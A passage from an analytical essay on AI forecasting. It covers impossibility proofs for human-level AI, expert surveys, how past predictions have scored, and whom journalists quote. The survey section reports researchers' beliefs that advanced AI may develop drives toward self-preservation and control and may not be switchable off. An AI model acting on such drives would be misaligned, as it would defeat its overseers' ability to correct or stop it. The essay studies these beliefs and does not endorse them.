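However, a system may cope with new situations even if no theorem guarantees that it will, and Landgrebe and Smith believe that the human brain does this. Their example of a gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can have a simple, complete mathematical model. They acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, but then non-ergodicity alone cannot be the reason those systems are impossible to model.

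The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, also objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible with current mathematics, and that they do not prove that no other kind of model could exist. Smith's own words support the point about current mathematics. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes him as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Such a revolution may be very unlikely, but if it could make the task possible, the task is not mathematically impossible.

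Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. Human drivers have accidents, and a self-driving car needs to be about as safe as they are, not provably safe. He distinguishes simulating a person, which means producing the same results by any route, from emulating one, which means following the same internal steps. Human-level AI needs only enough simulation to fall within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith partly allow for this in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), where they accept that computers can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But they would need to show that every partial emulation falls short of human performance, and their argument about perfect models does not show this.

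### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something that looks much stronger, a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data, and they make her job easy. They assume that:

- human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists
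- she has perfect data, made up of situations and the behaviours people may show in them
- she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet
- her program has to fit within some maximum length *K*
- she succeeds if, with a reasonable probability, she finds a program that does slightly better than chance.

For a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of human-like ones. The program *A* has to satisfy

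Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to do a little better than that.

The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

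Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a predictive program must exist; otherwise, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable. Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of human thought.

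The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the gap in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The contradiction arises only if the learning method works on any data that a computer can efficiently generate, including data built to be as hard as possible. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, a record of people's chess moves contains almost only legal moves. A method could use such patterns and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance.

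Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The same reasoning then "proves" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, although machines have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type can be hard.

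Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Its defenders could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Guerzhoy gives the example of messages encrypted with a secret key, which no outsider can predict, but failing to predict them would hardly count against a machine's intelligence. He does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

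Even a repaired proof would not rule out human-level AI under every definition. Van Rooij and colleagues define success as choosing behaviours that people would choose. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks only about machines doing the work better than people, which they could do without behaving as people would.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that such proofs rest on P ≠ NP or similar assumptions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. He suggests that evolution is evidence against the sceptics, because if producing beings with human language is intractable for any physical process, their appearance on Earth was either a fantastically unlikely accident or a sign that P = NP. This argument goes too far. Intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a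 problem grow with its size, and it is compatible with one success that took billions of years and a lot of resources. For the same reason, engineers cannot tell from an intractability result alone what resources human-level AI would need.

### What might language models lack?

Far more researchers doubt that current methods can produce human-level AI than doubt that it is possible at all. Three quarters of the AAAI's respondents thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI, and only 27 percent of the experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it.

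Critics differ on what current systems lack. LeCun argues that intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions, and that language models lack one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that language models cannot reason about interventions, such as what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-authors stress reliability in unfamiliar situations. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that a high score after training on huge amounts of similar material is therefore weak evidence of it.

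Guerzhoy asks whether each such argument is that a network cannot hold the missing ability or that it cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. Sceptics often compare language models with much simpler programs that predict the next word from the last few. Because those programs look back only a fixed number of words, they cannot add numbers of arbitrary length, however much data they are trained on. Neural networks are less limited. A theorem from around 1989 shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. This suggests that a network could hold a world model, so Guerzhoy reads LeCun's and Pearl's arguments as claims about learning. He places Marcus's arguments partly among claims about what networks can hold and partly among claims about intractability.

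Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that the theorem shows suitable settings for the network exist, but doesn't show that training will find them.

Optimists answer that developers no longer rely only on training larger models on more text. After learning to imitate text, a model can practise on problems with checkable answers, with training that rewards whatever succeeds. A model that adds unreliably can write and run a short program that adds correctly. A model whose first attempt is often wrong can make hundreds and keep one that passes a test. People compensate for their limits in similar ways, such as by using pen and paper to multiply large numbers.

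These remedies work best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. They help less with tasks such as comforting a patient or judging a business partner's honesty, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. The optimists' case is therefore strong for many kinds of desk work but incomplete for other work.

The two camps can also describe the same machine differently. If a language model that searches, runs code and learns by practice reaches human level, an optimist can say current methods were enough, while LeCun can say developers had to add what he said was missing. Unless the sceptics state beforehand which additions would count as a new method, no result can show who was right.

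### Past claims of incapacity

Claims that machines cannot do a specific task are easier to test if critics and supporters agree on what was claimed. In the 1960s Dreyfus said that no computer could yet play decent chess, and soon afterwards he lost to a program called Mac Hack. His opponents celebrated, but he protested that he had never said a computer would not learn to play.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made a bolder claim in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that AGI is impossible because there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and so no program can emulate it. If emulating dialogue means holding a conversation that people cannot distinguish from a human one, language models had done this by early 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that they meant everything that happens in human dialogue, including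 the speakers' shifting intentions, but then no conversation could refute their claim.

In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues wrote that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", referring to how closely the systems behave like humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR's record for the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled within three weeks in the spring of 2026. METR does not measure likeness to human behaviour, but its results contradict the claim by van Rooij and colleagues if they also meant useful ability.

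One respondent to the 2025 survey wrote that language models lacked "the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge". By the start of 2026, models had solved some open mathematical problems. Marcus and his co-authors attributed this to recombining known techniques. Larger results later that year weaken this defence. Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and a new theorem is new knowledge however it was proved.

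Landgrebe and Smith's best evidence in 2026 comes from problems with the tests used to measure AI. Developers had long reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the top scores were near 80 percent. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models scored about 23 percent when the test came out in 2025.

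This shows that the old scores were unreliable, but not that they were all too high. Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct solutions. The 59.4 percent also does not describe the whole set, because the 138 problems were ones that a model had failed. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are harder, that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and that models show real if "more modest" ability on tests designed to prevent memorising. This last point is hard to reconcile with their prediction, in the same article, that machines will be unable to cope with material absent from their training.

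The record so far counts against sceptics who said that language models could not write working software or find new proofs, but much less against those who doubt that the models are reliable without supervision. Even Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective for programming when people review the output carefully.

### Why the dates differ

Researchers who agree about possibility and method can still give dates decades apart. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how long a software task a model would be able to complete, with 80 percent success, by the end of the year. The median answers were fairly similar, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the public expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2037, while the experts expected it in 2030.

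The experts' median year for AGI, an AI that can do nearly all desk work, was 2050 if it arrives this century. That is about twenty years after their median for an AI that can do a programmer's full day of work. The gap between the superforecasters' medians is almost the same. Both groups seem to think that most of the remaining difficulty lies outside programming.

Researchers disagree about what will happen in the years ahead. Some expect AI to speed up its own development. Others expect bottlenecks, steps that stay slow however capable the software becomes, such as building chip factories or waiting for the results of long experiments. Still others include in their forecasts the time firms will take to adopt the technology.

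An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose everyone agrees in 2026 that human-level AI requires another 30 years of research at the present pace. If AI makes the pace of research grow continuously at a rate of *g* a year, *W* years of work at the present pace will take ln(1 + *gW*)/*g* years. In the table, *g* is 30 percent.

| Belief | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
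| Research continues at the present pace | 30 | 2056 |
| AI speeds up all of it | 8 | 2034 |
| AI speeds up four fifths, and the rest still takes six years | 13 | 2039 |
| The same, and what counts is wide use, ten years later | 23 | 2049 |

The four forecasters agree about how much work is left, but their dates span 22 years because they disagree about how fast future research will go. They could not resolve this by looking at today's models. The same disagreement separates the researchers who told Field and colleagues that they doubted explosive growth from the experts who speak of 2027.

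Adoption can also come before the capability. Many of the LEAP experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, while their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. These figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians.

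### Two views of what AI is

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's attempt to find the beliefs behind such disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. About two thirds of the sample were academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

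Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). The ones on date and method divided them:

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

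The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which fits a group of seven people. The statement about AGI being too far away also combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could agree because that is distant, or disagree because preparation takes decades.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters are tendencies rather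 than separate camps, because Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, which is modest, and 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Respondents' familiarity with safety research correlated with which cluster they fell into. Field asked about "scalable oversight", ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. 21 percent knew that term well or fairly well, though the article's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

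Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But his data would also fit if people worried first and learned about safety later, or if a job or fellowship in safety led to both. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

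Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although 63 percent had at most heard of the term for the theory behind that expectation. Many of them presumably use empirical risk minimisation at work, which means choosing a model by its average error on training data, but 43 percent had at most heard of the term.

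In the survey's one test of cause and effect, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as someone explained the argument to them. It does not show that knowledge has no effect, because the texts took only a few minutes to read and the groups were small.

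### Facts or definitions?

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith require a machine that reproduces the whole behaviour of a complex system, while Rapaport requires one that falls within the human range, so both could be right about the machines they have in mind. Similarly, van Rooij's argument is about human-like AI and the AI Impacts surveys are about machines that do better than human workers, so their conclusions could both be right too.

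Researchers still disagree a good deal when they are given the same definition. Field gave all his respondents the same definition of AGI, and their answers still varied widely when he asked whether it was too far away to worry about. The AI Impacts respondents also all read the same description of the full automation of labour, yet they split sharply over whether it would happen by 2100. Some of them may have understood the description differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole split. They also seem to have disagreed about matters of fact, particularly whether machines can stay reliable in situations unlike their training and how far AI can speed up research. Experiments can answer both questions, but experiments on reliability have to use tasks the machines were not trained on.

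## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Nobody can yet judge most forecasts of human-level AI, because the predicted dates are still in the future. Researchers can test forecasters sooner by checking their predictions of intermediate milestones, such as a robot folding laundry. They can also compare forecasters who answered the same question, and look at how forecasts change as news arrives.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

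Revisions to forecasts are a weaker test of accuracy. Forecasters who use all the available information shouldn't revise their forecasts in a predictable direction, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were biased. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of AGI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, have moved from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Either the earlier forecasters reacted too slowly to progress in AI, or the later ones overreacted.

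### Predictions that have come due

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember the prediction if it fails.

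Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column showed how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Their study is therefore no evidence that experts know as little as non-experts.

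Not all the large surveys follow the 15-to-25-year pattern. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years. The figure fell to 38 years in 2022 and to 24 years in 2023, which is within the range.

The target dates of a few long-range forecasts have passed. At least 37 percent of the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 expected human-level machines within 50 years, and by the definitions in later surveys they were wrong. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2022, and AI Impacts' 2016 respondents gave a stricter version of it a 10 percent chance by 2025. Neither happened, but that was the most likely result whether the true chance was 10 percent or 1 percent, so it is little help in judging how accurate the forecasts were.

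### Checking the task milestones

AI Impacts' survey forecasts are easier to check when they concern specific tasks. In their report on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues acknowledged a reason to doubt expert forecasts, citing a long-term study in which political experts predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped that technical progress would be more regular than politics, and noted that many of their milestones were forecast to occur within a decade, when the predictions could be checked.

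The table shows the year by which respondents as a group thought each task had a 50% chance of being feasible, and the year of the first public result that plausibly meets the task's description. The forecasts are from 2016, except the one for an unsolved mathematical problem, which is from 2023.

| Task | Predicted | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
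| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | No clear case |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 |
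| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. Pluribus, a poker program, beat leading professionals in 2019 but did not enter the World Series. OpenAI's Codex wrote simple programs in 2021. The date for the essay is the release of GPT-4. Patrick Levermore, who scored the 2016 forecasts, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of his article that GPT-4 probably meets the description. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, well above the best human entrant.

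StarCraft II is the hardest task to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of human players in 2019, but it took data directly from the game, whereas the task required playing from a video of the screen. Respondents also had to estimate when a top laboratory could do each task within a year if it chose to, and a laboratory might have mastered StarCraft by 2022 if it had kept trying.

The respondents were too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about language, code and especially mathematics, where they were wrong by about 25 years. However, the eight tasks are not a fair sample, because they were picked for being easy to date.

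Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 tasks. By his estimate, the experts expected about 9 to happen by February 2023. He judged that 10 had, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The experts' Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better). If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

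This result is respectable but not remarkable. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31 percent chance, would have scored about 0.21. But nobody knew in 2016 how many it would achieve, and Levermore made the experts look slightly worse than they were by rounding their probabilities down. On the other hand, he finished just before GPT-4 came out, when the largest errors on the list, those in mathematics, were not yet visible. He found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over fifty.

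### The forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people for the website AI Digest about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most were readers of the site's newsletter or followers on X, and they answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

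| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
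| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but many respondents answered after OpenAI reported, while the survey was open, that its new o3 model had scored about 24 percent. According to Binksmith and colleagues, this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. These early respondents had badly underestimated progress, and those who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

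Out-of-date information also explains part of the two largest underestimates. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35 percent, although a government institute had already measured 45 percent. The revenue figure was partly from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even from that starting point, revenue grew 4.8 times in a year. The group expected rapid progress in AI, yet many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

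Some questions were hard to score. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high". OpenAI then changed its rating system. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said the question could no longer be settled, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The second group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This does not settle who is right about HLMI, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work.

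Some of the best-known optimists did well. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland reports in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had predicted too much progress.

In other comparisons, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which experts underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. So did superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. However, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* analyzed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones and found that the site's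 forecasts about AI clearly beat naive baselines.

### The length of software tasks

In a survey for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, which the Mythos preview passed before the survey closed.

The experts' median of 3.4 hours was probably also too low, because stronger models have come out since May. Some panelists may have seen the Mythos result before answering. If so, the medians for those who had not seen it could have been even lower.

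The experts' two forecasts also imply an oddly sharp slowdown from 2027. They expected the length to grow about 2.3 times in the eight months to the end of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, but then to take until 2030 to grow by roughly the same factor and reach eight hours. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. A slowdown is possible, and one jump of this kind does not establish a trend, but the 2030 forecast already looks too late.

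### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous mathematical questions, called the Millennium Prize problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem".

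| By | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Not given | 10% | Not given |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, was proved with AI in November.

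The panel's question has not officially been settled, however. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, explains the conditions. "Substantially assist" means that five specialist mathematicians would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. "Solved" means that the Clay Institute has declared the problem solved, which it does only when the solution has been published for at least two years and is generally accepted. This process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture.

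A "yes" therefore cannot come before late 2028. The experts who gave 10 percent for 2027 underestimated AI's ability to do the mathematics, but they also underestimated how long the official process would take. If the institute takes until 2031, the official answer for 2030 will be "no". An expert who had said 10 percent would then get a better Brier score (0.01) than one who had said 50 percent (0.25), although the second had the better idea of what AI could do.

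Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of it, not because he doubted AI. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Other panelists who gave low numbers pointed to the same rule, so the median of 10 percent is not proof that experts failed to see the result coming.

If we assume that the institute accepts at least one of the proofs by 2040, the event favours the 81 percent forecast over the 30 percent one. It does not show that 81 percent was right or that 30 percent was wrong, because events with a 30 percent chance happen three times in ten. Suppose a reader in 2025 had thought the two figures equally likely to be correct. After the event, the chance that 81 percent was the correct figure would be 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.30), or 73 percent.

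Judging the accuracy of a forecaster's probabilities requires many events. Even if a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 60 percent chance, anywhere from 50 to 70 of them could easily happen. Two solved Millennium problems are also less informative than two unrelated events, because the same advances in AI made both solutions possible.

The event is a better test of the reasons experts gave. Many who gave low probabilities doubted that the existing type of AI could solve such a problem. One mathematician wrote that AI could get new results, but only ones that would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". That may have been true of the models of 2025, but within about a year it proved to be a bad reason to expect little by 2030. Some panelists pointed out that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, but that record turned out to be a poor guide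 to what AI would do.

Forecasts on Metaculus were no closer. A related forecast from November 2025, shown on the page of isinlor's question *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), put the next solution by a human or machine in September 2031. In December 2024, 223 people answering Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* gave AI a 40 percent chance of solving the next one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has stricter criteria, requiring an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

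The word "independently" could matter, because mathematicians dispute the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute also affects whether the proof meets the 2023 AI Impacts survey's definition of the task, which Grace and colleagues worded as solving such a problem "without more input from humans". It matters much less for the panel's question, which allowed for human help.

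### Company leaders and their critics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it first, about two months after the latest date Hassabis had suggested. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his own forecast, and it helped make that forecast more accurate. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems, but he was proved wrong within 15 months.

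Other leaders' forecasts have been less accurate. In March 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. By most standards it was not. As late as April 2026, the best model METR had tested could not reliably complete software tasks that take an expert two hours. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI's share grew quickly, but in September people were still writing much of the world's new code.

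According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, leaders of the top laboratories have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates between 2026 and 2029. These forecasts can be checked soon, but many of the researchers who disagree with them have named dates around the middle of the century, which nobody can check for decades. Lists of failed predictions will therefore tend to include more from optimists than from sceptics, whichever side turns out to be more accurate.

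## Which experts do journalists quote?

Most people never read a survey of AI researchers and instead get expert opinion from news stories, for which a reporter has chosen one or two people to quote. Media scholars study these choices through content analysis, in which they code and count features of many articles, such as the employers of the people who appear in them. None of the main counts goes past 2024, and they cover AI news in general, with no separate figures for stories about human-level AI.

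### Company news and company sources

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, examined 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60 percent of the articles dealt with companies' new products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, six times the government's share, and academia supplied 17 percent. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12 percent of the articles.

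The institute's announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the main figure as a share of *articles*, a third of which it says were based on industry sources. The researchers later described the same 33 percent as a share of unique sources, which is a weaker claim, since one article can quote a company and three professors. If "unique" means each person counts once, the figure counts Musk the same as someone who appeared once, and industry's share of all quotations could be well above a third.

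The subjects of the articles explain some of the imbalance. A reporter who covers a new phone will quote the company that makes it and has little need to quote a professor. The 33 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of whom reporters quote in stories about whether machines can match people.

### The scholars whom the press names

A year later, the institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) looked at which academics get into the news. The researchers searched Google Scholar, an index of academic publications, for people who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a speciality and had a British or American university email address. They took the 150 most cited in each country, then removed Alan Turing, who had died 65 years earlier but had hundreds of news mentions, and one other British scholar whose data were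 unreliable. They then searched a news database for each name together with AI keywords, in 34 British and 80 American outlets, from September 1980 to September 2019.

| | UK (149 scholars) | US (150 scholars) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions for the ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Those ten scholars' share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Scholars with no mentions at all | 92 | 84 |
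| Scholars employed by a company | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Women | 10 | 8 |
| Their share of mentions | 1.4% | 11.4% |

Only twelve people in the two countries had more than 30 mentions each, and together they accounted for 64.1 percent of all mentions. Nine of the twelve had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers.

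Brennen and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of a company job, citations, gender, field and length of career. A company job was the strongest predictor. British scholars with company jobs got 34.6 times as many mentions as otherwise similar scholars, and American ones got 20.6 times as many. These multiples are very rough. If the standard errors are on the usual logarithmic scale, they imply a range of about 11 to 108 times for Britain and 9 to 48 for the United States. Each year since a scholar's first publication added 7 or 8 percent to mentions, which roughly doubles them over a decade.

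In the model, academic citations were not significantly related to news mentions. Everyone in the sample was already among the most cited in the country, so this result doesn't show that reporters ignore academic standing. Reporters could strongly prefer these 299 people to thousands of lesser-known researchers without distinguishing among the 299 by citation count.

The effect of company jobs is also hard to interpret. Brennen and colleagues recorded whether scholars worked for a company in 2019 but counted mentions going back to 1980. If a company hired a famous professor in 2018, all earlier press mentions of that professor counted as industry mentions. They acknowledge that company jobs may result from fame as well as contribute to it. One British journalist they interviewed said that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". They also counted mentions rather than quotations.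 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had an academic email address on his profile, and a business story about his company would name him whether or not the reporter had interviewed him.

Women were 6 percent of the sample and got 6.7 percent of the mentions, so the press named them roughly in proportion to their numbers. The sample was drawn by citations, so the low share of women reflects who gets cited and is not evidence about reporters. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), however, describes a sample of experts with 6 percent women as evidence of bias against female experts. The American women got about four times as many mentions as comparable men, but there were only eight of them, so one or two well-known names could produce that result.

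### Newspapers after ChatGPT

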